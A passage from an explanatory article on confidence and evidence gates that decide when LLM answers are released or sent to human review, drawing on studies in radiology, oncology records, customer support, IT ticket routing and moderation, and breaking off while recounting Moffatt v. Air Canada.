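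AWS describes grounding as correctness "based on the information provided in the reference source", as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. A draft that accurately repeats an obsolete page should therefore pass, so a grounding threshold of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the released answers will be correct. Sufficiency tests can also pass when the source is wrong, because Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency explicitly allows the documents to contain a wrong answer.

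### One returns question through both gates

Suppose the shopper's opened headphones are the in-ear kind, which a separate page excludes from the retailer's general 30-day policy, so the right answer is no. The confidence gate has a threshold of 0.90, and the model's stated confidence is 0.93 every time. The evidence gate requires sufficient documents and a grounding score of at least 0.85. All scores in this table are invented for illustration.

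| What happens | Draft | Confidence gate | Evidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds both pages | No | 0.93: releases a correct answer | Sufficient, 0.95: releases a correct answer |
| Search finds both pages, model overlooks the exception | Yes | 0.93: releases an error | Sufficient, 0.40: withholds |
| Search finds only delivery information | Yes | 0.93: releases an error | Insufficient: withholds |
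| Search finds only the general policy | Yes | 0.93: releases an error | Sufficient, 0.95: releases an error |
| Search finds an old policy without the exception | Yes | 0.93: releases an error | Sufficient, 0.95: releases an error |

The evidence gate catches two errors that the flat confidence score lets through. It catches the first only if the support test evaluates both pages together. A test that requires only one passage to agree with the draft would accept the general policy as support and let the error through.

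In the last two rows, the documents give a complete and plausible answer that is wrong. A better confidence score probably wouldn't help much, because the model has read the misleading page. The retailer could fix the documents instead, by mentioning the exception on the general policy page and deleting old versions.

The deployer can allow for bad documents when estimating how often released answers will be right. Say 97% of the drafts that pass the evidence gate agree with their source, and 90% of the sources are complete and current. If these are independent, and drafts that disagree with their source are always wrong, the accuracy of released answers is

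$$0.97 \times 0.90 = 0.873.$$

That misses a 90% target even though the support test is almost perfect. The deployer therefore needs to set an evidence gate's thresholds using labels for whether each answer was right, since labels for agreement with the source would put this gate at 97%. Checking whether the score falls when the supporting passage is removed is also useful, but it can't show that the passage was wrong.

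## Whether gates catch dangerous errors in medicine

The released error rate counts every wrong answer the same, but in medicine some wrong answers are harmless and others could injure a patient. If the dangerous errors tend to have high confidence scores, a gate can halve the error rate without preventing most of the harm.

### Weighting errors by harm

The cost rule from the case for calibration, which weighs the cost $r$ of a review against the cost $w$ of an error, can take harm into account. In medicine $w$ depends on what a doctor would do after believing the answer, so each answer $a$ needs its own threshold:

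$$\text{release } a \text{ if } p > 1 - \frac{r}{w_a}.$$

A gate with a single threshold is either too lenient for the most dangerous answers or too strict for the harmless ones. To do better, the deployer has to know how harmful each answer would be if it were wrong.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, collected labels of this kind for RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. Before any model answered, a radiologist reviewed all 865 options and marked 289 as high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, "unsafe", applied to 85 options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation.

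Thirty-four open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters then answered every question under six conditions. They saw the question alone, or with one of five kinds of added text:

- a short explanation by the radiologist (clean evidence)
- the same explanation plus one distracting sentence
- the result of a single search of Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site
- a report written by a system that searched Radiopaedia in several steps
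- as much retrieved text as the model could take in.

The radiologist knew the correct answer when writing the clean evidence, so the results with that evidence show the most that good documents could achieve, and no real search system could be expected to match them.

Confidence in this study means agreement among samples. Wind and colleagues had most models answer each question 20 times and measured how concentrated the answers were. If a share $p_a$ of the samples chose option $a$ out of $K$ options, the score is

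$$c = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a}{\ln(K+1)},$$

where the extra 1 makes room for unusable responses. The score is 1 when all samples agree. On a question with four options, 19 matching answers out of 20 give 0.88, and 18 give at most 0.798. A threshold of 0.80 is therefore strict, since it takes at least 19 matching answers to pass.

Most of the high-risk errors would have passed the gate. The table gives averages over the 34 models, with errors as shares of all questions.

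| Added text | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk errors scoring 0.80 or more | Share of high-risk errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| Clean evidence and a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
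| Maximum text | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 57% |

The last column divides the fourth column by the third. The result is approximate because Wind and colleagues counted high-risk errors in a single answer per question, but counted confident high-risk errors in the majority answer across samples. A gate at 0.80 would have stopped about a third of the high-risk errors when the model answered without documents, and only slightly more than a fifth when it used multi-step search.

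Without documents, mean confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With multi-step search, these figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. Confidence was slightly higher on high-risk errors than on all wrong answers, which averaged 86.8% without documents and 90.6% with multi-step search. A gate that lowers the average error rate in this test would therefore probably catch dangerous errors no better than errors overall, and perhaps slightly less well. Unsafe answers had lower mean confidence without documents, at 83.8%, but there were fewer than four per model.

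Multi-step search gave more correct answers than a single search but also more high-risk errors. Suppose one high-risk error counts as much as $w$ other errors. The weighted error total per 100 questions is then $14.4 + 9.6w$ for the single search and $11.6 + 10.3w$ for multi-step search, so multi-step search is worse when $w$ is above 4. A gate at 0.80 would widen the difference in high-risk errors from 0.7 to 2.3 per 100 questions, because multi-step search made the models more confident in their mistakes.

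Clean evidence reduced confident high-risk errors in all 34 models, but only because the models made fewer errors. The high-risk errors that remained still had a mean confidence of 85.4%.

Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence differs too little between correct answers and high-risk errors for a gate to work. They suggest that a gap of 30 percentage points would be needed but don't derive that figure, and they don't report how many correct answers a gate would have to withhold to stop a given share of the high-risk errors. An average gap of 7 points could come from a minority of errors with very low scores, which a gate would catch. The column of released errors is therefore stronger evidence than the averages, though it covers only one threshold.

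The harm labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist, who did not see the original labels, agreed with 59.8% of the high-risk labels, while coin tosses would have matched about half. The absolute rates could be quite different with another radiologist's labels. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because they all use the same labels, but the 0.7-point difference between the two kinds of search is still small for a set of 200 questions.

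### When several models make the same dangerous mistake

A hospital might try to catch dangerous errors by asking several models and releasing only the answers they agree on. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models and took each group's majority vote as its answer. The group with the largest models combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1. When given no documents, it answered 85.5% of the questions correctly and made high-risk errors on 7.5%.

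A group's confidence score was the share of samples that chose a model's most frequent answer, averaged over the group's three models. For the group of large models, every high-risk error scored above 0.80, so a gate at 0.80 would have stopped none of them. The same was true with a single search, where 5.0% of the answers were high-risk errors. Requiring the three models to agree would not have solved the problem either, because all three chose the same wrong option on 7.0% of the questions without documents and on 9.0% with a single search.

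Many of the dangerous errors came from the same few questions. Without documents, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. All 34 got one question about a child's brain scan wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. A hospital that finds such a cluster in its own tests could send that kind of question to a doctor regardless of the model's confidence score, which would catch errors that a stricter threshold can't.

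### Confidence that follows the answer

In radiology, a model may also look at the scan itself. In *Answer or Defer?* (2026), Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues gave eight open models single slices of brain MRI scans and asked whether each showed a tumour or gross abnormality. The models answered yes or no and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 3,888 slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 70% of those slices had a marked abnormality. The other 2,682 came from healthy volunteers.

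On the patients' slices, no threshold kept errors among the released answers to 5% or less for any model, even though the researchers searched for thresholds after seeing which answers were right. When the limit was 10%, Google's Gemma 4 12B could release answers for 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could release answers for more than 2.5%.

The reason is that confidence depended more on whether the model answered yes or no than on whether it was right. Gemma's average confidence was 0.97 for both correct and wrong "yes" answers, and 0.905 for both correct and wrong "no" answers. This score can't separate right from wrong among the "yes" answers or among the "no" answers, so a threshold between 0.905 and 0.97 mostly separates "yes" from "no".

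Whether this looks like good or bad confidence depends on the patients. Let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers, $\mu$ the average confidence in each answer, and $a$ the share of each answer that is correct. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between confidence $c$ and correctness $z$ into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})(a_{\text{yes}}-a_{\text{no}}) + \text{covariance within each answer}.$$

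For Gemma, $\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$ is about 0.065. On the glioma patients, its "yes" answers were right 83% of the time and its "no" answers 44%, so the first part is positive and higher confidence goes with correct answers. On the healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the first part is negative and Gemma's wrong answers have higher confidence than its correct ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, although it was close to zero for some.

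Sabbaghziarani and colleagues compared the gate with a rule that ignores confidence and accepts all "yes" answers, all "no" answers, or everything. These are the results for four of the models on the patients' slices, with a target error rate of at most 20%.

| Model | Answer with higher confidence | Share of those answers correct | Coverage with the gate | Coverage with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
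| MedGemma 4B | No | 38.1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Yes | 82.6% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Yes | 77.4% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 79.8% | 57.8% | 0% |

MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained on medical material, appears to have been more confident in its "no" answers, most of which were wrong. A threshold therefore tended to keep its worse answers, while accepting every "yes" would have met the target. Qwen's result supports the gate only weakly, because its "yes" answers missed the target by just 0.2 percentage points and the gate had to remove very few errors to meet it.

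These figures count a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, though a missed tumour is usually worse. At the 20% target, all of Gemma's released errors were false alarms. Another model, InternVL2.5-8B, was more confident when it answered "no", and 68% of those answers missed a marked abnormality. A strict threshold on this model's confidence would tend to send the "yes" answers to a doctor and release the "no" answers, including those that missed a tumour.

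Stated confidence also gave little warning about small abnormalities, which the models missed most often. The models found between 3% and 46% of those measuring 0.25 to 1 cm². The share of abnormalities that Qwen3.6-27B found nearly doubled from the smallest to the largest, but its mean confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

Testing a gate on the wrong group could mislead a hospital. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on the healthy volunteers without withholding any answers because it rarely answered "yes", but it missed more than half of the patients' abnormal slices. Even within one source, the error rate depends on the share of slices that are abnormal. At the original share of 70%, 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong, and this would rise to 81% if only 10% of the slices were abnormal.

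Some of the errors may not be real, because the correct answers came from outlines that experts drew using several types of scan, and an abnormality they marked may not be visible on the single slice a model saw. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for four models, using only large abnormalities and normal slices far from any marked area. Still, no threshold met the 5% target. Results at looser targets were less stable, and GLM's coverage at the 20% target rose from 2.5% to 56%.

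### Training on medical images

These eight models had no special training in stating confidence. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to state their confidence better on multiple-choice questions about medical images.

They prepared four versions of each training question by combining the real image or a black square with the original options or a set in which they had replaced the wrong ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became its target confidence. Training also compared versions. If replacing the image with a black square lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.3, confidence should fall by 0.5 as well. For two versions $j$ and $k$, with confidence $\hat c$ and accuracy $\hat a$, the penalty is

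$$\bigl[(\hat c_j - \hat c_k) - (\hat a_j - \hat a_k)\bigr]^2.$$

This penalty is meant to teach the model to base its confidence on what is visible in the image. Without it, MedGemma's AUROC on the kind of questions used for training was 0.736 instead of 0.926.

| Questions | MedGemma's accuracy before training | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used for training) | 70.5% | 0.628 | 0.926 | 0.146 | 0.184 |
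| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.445 | 0.097 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.656 | 0.184 |

Senoglu and colleagues then simulated a system that sends low-confidence answers to a doctor. On new OmniMedVQA questions, with a threshold of 3 on a ten-point scale, MedGemma flagged 0.1% of its answers before training and caught practically none of its errors. After training, it flagged 10.6% of its answers and caught 49.8% of its errors. SteerConf, which prompts the untrained model at several levels of caution and combines the results, flagged 4.6% and caught 9.9%.

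These figures use the same threshold for both models, but the doctor reviews a different number of answers for each, so they exaggerate the effect of training on the confidence scores. A fairer comparison has the doctor review 106 of 1,000 cases for each model. The untrained model makes 295 errors, so even if all 106 reviewed answers were wrong, 189 errors would remain. The trained model makes 195 errors. The doctor reviews 97 of them, leaving 98 among the 894 released answers, an error rate of about 11%. Training therefore left fewer errors than perfect flagging would have left with the untrained model, partly because it also raised accuracy on these questions by ten percentage points.

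The benefit disappeared on MedXpertQA, the hardest set, whose questions take several steps of clinical reasoning. With a stricter threshold of 6, the number of wrong answers MedGemma released fell from 76 to 25 per 100 cases. But its AUROC was still near 0.5, so the gate withheld right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Roughly three in four released answers were probably still wrong, so a doctor would have had little more reason to trust one than before. The lower ECE on this set reflects lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

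Senoglu and colleagues did not label errors by harm, so their results don't show whether the half the gate caught included the most dangerous ones.

### Scores built from doctors' past decisions

The best results for a medical gate come from a more routine task. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers who compare cancer drugs need to know each patient's line of therapy, meaning whether a treatment was the first, second or a later attempt. A change of drugs may start a new line or continue the old one. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini classified all 780 changes, which clinicians had already classified for an earlier study.

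The model disagreed with the clinicians on 56 changes, many of which belonged to a few difficult types. Changes involving high-dose chemotherapy with a stem-cell transplant were 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors. The model's stated confidence gave little warning of errors, since 96% of the scores were 8 or more out of 10. A patient's overall score, the product of the scores for all their changes, therefore depended mostly on how many changes they had.

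Oni and colleagues built a different score from the clinicians' decisions. It groups similar changes, such as adding a drug or repeating a combination. Suppose that clinicians have reviewed $n_g$ changes in a group and judged $a_g$ of them to be new lines. The estimated rate of new lines is

$$r_g = \frac{a_g+1}{n_g+2}.$$

If the model calls a change a new line, its initial probability of being wrong is $\pi = 1-r_g$. If it says the old line continues, $\pi = r_g$. The method then looks at how often clinicians overturned calls of the same kind in the same group. With $e$ overturned out of $n$, the estimate becomes

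$$\hat p = \frac{e + 4\pi}{n+4}, \qquad \text{confidence} = 1-\hat p.$$

For example, if clinicians labeled 19 of 20 similar changes as new lines, $\pi$ is 0.09 when the model also calls the change a new line. If clinicians have overturned none of 18 such calls, the confidence is 0.98. In a disputed group, where clinicians labeled half of the changes as new lines and overturned two of five model calls, the confidence is 0.56. A patient's score is the product of the confidences for all of their changes.

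In the simulation, clinicians reviewed the patients with the lowest scores first, a few at a time, and the scores were updated after each round. The aim was to reduce the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5%.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed to reach 5% |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest score from past decisions first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (ideal) | 29.8% |

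The new score reduced the work by 28% compared with stated confidence and by 46% compared with random review. Stated confidence still reduced it by 24% compared with random review, even though most of its scores were nearly the same. Longer histories have more opportunities for error, so a score that mainly reflects their length is somewhat useful.

The 5% target is the share of all patients with an error, including patients whose records clinicians had corrected. When the target was reached, about 9% of unreviewed patients still had an error. This 9% is the released error rate, as the term is used for other gates.

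A team using the method can't see the remaining errors, so it would need an estimate of the error rate to know when to stop. The estimate from the new scores fell to 5% after a median of 56% of patients had been checked, somewhat later than the true rate did. By then the true rate was 2.1%, and it was at or below 5% in all 100 simulated groups. The estimate from stated confidence didn't fall to 5% until 84% of patients had been checked. A team that stopped when the estimate reached 5% would therefore check about a third fewer patients with the new score than with stated confidence.

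All 100 groups came from the same 136 patients, so the consistent results provide little evidence about other hospitals or diseases. The simulation also treats every clinician's decision as correct. Oni and colleagues work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and their task was to select patients for research. An error in that selection could distort a comparison between drugs, but it would not directly change anyone's treatment.

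### From test questions to patients

None of these researchers tested a gate in live care, where its effect depends on what clinicians do with released and withheld answers. Wind and colleagues' labels describe what could happen if someone acted on an answer. A doctor who knows the patient might notice a mistake, or might be less likely to notice it because the system released the answer with a high score. None of the studies measured how often either happens.

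A withheld error also has to reach someone who corrects it. If a gate withholds a share $s$ of the errors and reviewers correct a share $v$ of those, the system prevents a share $s \times v$ of all errors. Senoglu and colleagues' gate withheld 49.8% of the errors on familiar questions, so if reviewers corrected 80% of those, the system would prevent about 40% of the errors. Reviewers might correct fewer when most of the answers they see are correct. In Luo and colleagues' simulated medical deployment, the gate withheld 97% of answers, which would have given reviewers a great many to check.

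Withholding an answer can harm a patient too. If a model correctly identifies a stroke and the gate puts the scan in a queue, the delay is part of the review cost $r$ in the cost rule. So $r$ is higher for a suspected stroke than for an old fracture, and it changes with the length of the queue. A hospital would have to measure these delays and the errors reviewers miss to find out whether a gate reduces harm overall.

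## What a gate does in customer service

In customer service, as in medicine, a gate is useful only if there is a sensible way to handle the questions whose answers it withholds. A support tool therefore has to decide whether to send the draft and, if not, whether to pass the question to an employee or just point the customer to a form or a web page.

Many tools use a single threshold, but a practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Abstain or Escalate*, recommends two. The tool sends drafts that score above the upper threshold to the customer and drafts that score between the two to an employee. If a draft scores below the lower threshold, the tool declines to answer and suggests where else to look. The post argues that a draft scored 0.65 is nearly right and an employee could fix it in five minutes, while one scored 0.40 is beyond the model's ability, so no amount of review would help.

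That argument skips a step. A low score means that the model is probably wrong, but an employee might still know the answer. Let $h$ be the chance that an employee resolves the question, $r$ the cost of a review and $d$ the cost of leaving the customer without an answer. Declining costs $d$ and escalating costs $r + (1-h)d$, so escalation is cheaper when

$$h\,d > r.$$

This condition doesn't include the model's score, so a lower threshold on the score makes sense only if employees also tend to fail on low-scoring questions, for example because many of these are about goods from another shop. The retailer can check whether employees fail on these questions by escalating a sample of them.

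### One day's questions and one employee

Suppose a retailer gets 600 questions about opening hours and 400 about refunds in a day, and its model's confidence scores are calibrated. One employee has six hours for reviews, enough for 120 at three minutes each. Each review costs 5. A wrong answer costs 20 for opening hours and 100 for refunds. Declining to answer costs 2 for opening hours, since the customer can check the shop's page, and 30 for refunds. The employee can resolve every question except the refund questions that score 0.20, nine in ten of which concern goods from another shop.

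| Question | Score | Number | Cost of releasing | Cost of escalating | Cost of declining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.98 | 540 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | Release |
| Opening hours | 0.80 | 60 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Decline |
| Refund | 0.97 | 200 | 3 | 5 | 30 | Release |
| Refund | 0.85 | 100 | 15 | 5 | 30 | Escalate |
| Refund | 0.60 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 30 | Escalate |
| Refund | 0.20 | 40 | 80 | 32 | 30 | Decline |

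For refunds, the cost rule sets the upper threshold at 0.95, and the lower one can be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.60. Questions about opening hours need only one threshold, at 0.90, because declining is always cheaper than a review.

A tool that escalated everything below 0.90 would send the employee 260 questions, more than twice the 120 she can handle. With separate thresholds she gets 160, still 40 too many. Her time should go first to the 60 questions scored 0.60, where a review saves 25 compared with declining, and then to 60 of those scored 0.85, where it saves 10 compared with releasing the draft. Releasing the other 40 drafts costs half as much as declining, but about six of those customers will get a wrong answer. Two more hours of staff time a day would save 400 after paying for the reviews.

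A tool with 100,000 cases a day and a 15% escalation rate needs about 95 full-time reviewers at three minutes per case, according to a post on tianpan.co. The post gives no source for its claim that most consumer products can sustain escalation rates of 8% to 15%.

Staffing plans should be based on the number of actual hand-offs, because the assistant's messages can be a misleading guide to it. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a redesigned support assistant with about 2,700 users. The share of responses that transferred a user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered a transfer fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the rate of actual hand-offs fell only slightly, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

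### When every ticket has the same score

If a model gives nearly every ticket the same confidence, a threshold sends staff either almost none of the tickets or almost all of them. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested this offline on a public collection of 47,837 IT help desk requests. The models assigned each ticket to one of eight categories. The penalty was 0 for a correct choice, 1 for a human check and 5 for a wrong choice, so automatic routing was worthwhile when the probability of a correct choice was above 0.80.

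OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with a few examples in the prompt, stated a confidence of 1.000 for all 1,000 test tickets and got 45.9% right. Any threshold would therefore have sent 541 tickets to the wrong place. Isotonic regression changed every score to 0.480, so the 0.80 threshold sent every ticket to staff. This reduced the cost from 2,705 to 1,000, but because the scores were still identical, no threshold could send only some of the tickets to staff. If staff had time to check only 120 tickets, they would have to pick them at random and would miss about 476 of the 541 errors.

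Gupta tested four language models with two prompts each. After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations sent every ticket to staff. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly.

A much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on word frequencies, did far better. Without a gate it misrouted 15.3% of tickets. With a threshold of 0.60 it routed 70.5% of tickets automatically and misrouted 3.5% of all tickets, or 5% of those it routed. Gupta chose this threshold using separate tickets. It is well below 0.80 because the classifier's scores understated how often it was right. Gupta's figures imply that the classifier was right on about 85% of tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and about 73% of those it scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Its probability of being right therefore passed 80% at a score of around 0.60.

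The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models saw only the category names and at most 24 examples. A company with thousands of labelled tickets should try the simple classifier first, but the results don't show how well a language model would do with proper definitions of the categories.

### What vendors advise

Companies that sell support tools often recommend a starting threshold. Twig's *How to Set a Confidence Threshold So AI Only Answers When Sure* suggests starting at 85% to 90%, then monitoring for two to four weeks and changing the threshold by two or three points at a time. It advises 92% to 95%, or mandatory human approval, for refunds and legal questions. It says that confidence scores are not strict probabilities, and it gives no measurements to support its starting range.

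In Gupta's test, a confidence threshold of 0.90 would have released all of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, of which 45.9% were right, and a third of the logistic regression's, of which 99.4% were right. A starting threshold of 85% to 90% is therefore of little use until the deployer has checked how often answers with those scores are correct.

Another vendor, My AskAI, rejects such thresholds and doesn't offer its customers one to adjust. Its *When Should AI Escalate to a Human?* (2026) argues that the confidence score in a modern support tool is usually just the model rating itself. Under its framework, the decision to answer depends on whether the assistant has the information and whether the stakes allow an automatic answer. An unsure assistant first asks a clarifying question, such as which order the customer means. It escalates if it still can't answer, if the topic is reserved for people,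 or if the customer is frustrated or asks for a person.

The objection holds for stated confidence, but not for token probabilities or scorers trained on graded answers. Something also has to judge whether the assistant has enough information. If the model does this itself, it applies a hidden threshold, and these thresholds varied widely among the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested. My AskAI counts a conversation as resolved when nobody escalated it, so its resolution rates don't measure how often customers left with a wrong answer.

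### Rules that override the score

Both vendors would send some topics to people regardless of the confidence score, as a hospital might with the kinds of question its models often get dangerously wrong. In customer service, this rule can also cover cases where a correct answer isn't enough, as when a customer is bereaved and shouldn't be talking to a machine.

Such a rule still depends on recognising the topic or the customer's state. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built at the British bank NatWest for customers who report a suspicious payment. It asks questions, then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A separate model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs those customers to another channel, such as a phone line to a specialist team. The paper does not describe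 a confidence gate.

The paper's results come from simulations and staff tests, not live customers, although it describes the assistant as deployed. Language models played the customers in about 3,000 cases based on past phone calls. With GPT-5, classification accuracy was 30.6% higher than with the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the improvement averaged 16.0%. The paper reports only these relative gains, so the share of misrouted cases is unknown.

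The hand-off model had precision and recall above 90%. At 90% recall, one in ten customers who need a hand-off would stay with the assistant. Precision depends on how common these customers are. If half of the test conversations needed a hand-off, 90% precision and recall would mean false alarms in 10% of the rest. At that same false alarm rate, if only 2% of live conversations needed a hand-off, 1,000 conversations would produce 18 correct hand-offs and 98 false alarms. A bank may well accept that many false alarms to protect vulnerable customers, but it needs enough staff to handle them.

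### A sales assistant with rules and a gate

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) combines fixed rules with a gate in an assistant for salespeople who quote prices to other businesses. When a customer asks for a discount or more time to pay, the assistant decides whether to commit, commit with conditions or hold, and whether to involve a manager. Liu and Du tested it only in simulation, on 1,512 decisions in 500 negotiations built from public data.

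A quote always goes to the manager if its profit margin is below 5% or its discount is above 8%. For other quotes, a language model answers multiple-choice questions, and the probability of its chosen option is the confidence score. Liu and Du set the thresholds on separate data so that at most 10% of accepted decisions were wrong. If the score is too low, a second model answers, and if its score is also too low, the salesperson decides.

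| Who handled the decision | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Manager, because of a fixed rule | 42.5% |
| Manager, because the model escalated | 3.5% |
| Salesperson | 19.5% |
| Nobody | 34.5% |

Liu and Du report that the system settled 38.0% of decisions automatically, but this figure includes 53 decisions that the model passed to the manager. Only 11 of those 53 escalations were justified, so escalating them is worthwhile only if missing a risky quote costs at least five times as much as a manager's review. Liu and Du did not estimate the cost of the manager's time.

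The gate did catch risks that the rules missed. The rules alone would have let through 49 decisions where no rule applied but a change in costs the next day pushed the margin below 5%. The model escalated 11 of these and the gate sent another 23 to the salesperson, which left 15 undetected. When the system settled a decision automatically, it was right about whether to commit 89.4% of the time, the same rate as the rules alone.

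The source of the score mattered here too. Option probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016, compared with 0.125 for the same model's stated confidence, and they also ranked errors better. The second model added little and determined only 1.5% of the commit decisions.

### When a review costs almost as much as an error

Content moderators must also choose between trusting a model and paying for a review. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to predict when a model's moderation decisions were wrong. It combined token probabilities, stated confidence and two flags the model could set, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy. The flags can also help route cases, since a senior reviewer can handle an ambiguous video but an unclear policy needs rewriting. They tested the scorer offline, on existing datasets.

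Bachar and colleagues estimated costs from reviewers' wages and the business lost through errors, and calculated that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. For GPT-4o-mini's decisions on texts, they report a cost of $132 and 331 escalations with the best simple score, compared with $38 and 148 escalations with the trained scorer. Trusting every decision would have cost $127, so by their accounting gating on the simple score was worse than having no gate.

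The $38 understates the full cost because the paper's formula charges for each error the gate misses but also subtracts the price of each error it catches. Trusting every answer would cost $127 for the test set's 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error. Reviews work out at about $0.54 each, so the trained scorer's 148 reviews alone cost about $80. Without the subtraction, its errors and reviews together cost roughly $120, barely less than trusting everything. The trained scorer is still much better than the simple one, whose 331 reviews alone would cost about $179.

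At these prices, even a perfect gate that escalated only the 150 errors would cost $81. Under the cost rule, the gate should release any decision that is more than 36% likely to be correct, which leaves few cases worth escalating. By the paper's formula, the trained scorer reduced the cost on videos from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o-mini but saved nothing for three open models.

### A gate in live customer support

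The best evidence from live service comes from the company T-Tech. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of what support staff did on screen. The model proposes the next step, such as opening a procedure, filling in a form or sending a message.

At first, staff accepted or corrected the steps that could affect a customer. These judgements were used to train a critic, a second model that scores each such step. The system now carries out a step only if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, an employee takes over until the system can continue. The company sets the threshold so that staff would accept a target share of the steps that reach it, for example 90%.

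In a week-long randomised test with about 15,500 customers per group, the system cut the average time staff spent on a customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. It completed 45% of sessions without an employee. Staff who rated the outcomes without knowing which group they came from found no significant difference in correctness. In another test, removing an employee's final confirmation reduced staff time by 20%, from 188 to 150 seconds (the paper gives the reduction as 25%).

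If a session had five steps, each independently right 90% of the time, it would be free of errors only 59% of the time, so a 90% target for each step sounds low. But the acceptance rate understates how often the steps were right, because 37% of the rejections that Borovkov and colleagues analysed reflected an employee's preferences or optional steps.

Staff accepted 85% to 92% of the system's proposals to click a control, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of its drafted messages. The system's success is therefore weaker evidence for a gate that mainly releases written answers. T-Tech's rules also require an employee's approval for irreversible account changes and for every consequential step on topics with too little training data. If quality drops on one topic, the system stops acting alone on that topic until the company has retrained it. The tests compared whole systems, so they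 don't show how much of the result is due to the gate.

### How people treat a wrong answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives reason to doubt that customers will notice the errors that a gate lets through. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers had chosen questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

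In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could ask for the AI's answer. Across the experiments in which people weren't paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with AI available. One experiment measured confidence, which rose from an average of 30 out of 100 without AI to 76 with it available.

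Offering 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one helped only a little. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments at every question, they declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. People also declined less often when the AI's answer came up automatically. With no payments, they declined 1% of the questions in that case, compared with 35% when they had no AI.

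These results don't show how customers treat an assistant that is usually right, and none of the experiments included a gate. According to an IBM Think article based on an interview with Capraro, the researchers also didn't test uncertainty labels or links to sources, and the paper had not yet passed peer review. Still, a deployer shouldn't count on customers to catch the errors that a gate lets through.

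A gate may also affect the employees who handle escalated questions. Twig recommends sending them the assistant's preliminary analysis with each question. Drafts that a gate withholds are wrong more often than average, and an employee who sees one before answering may be more inclined to accept it. None of these studies measured this effect, but a company could test for it by hiding the draft from some of its staff.

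### Who pays for a released error

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund.

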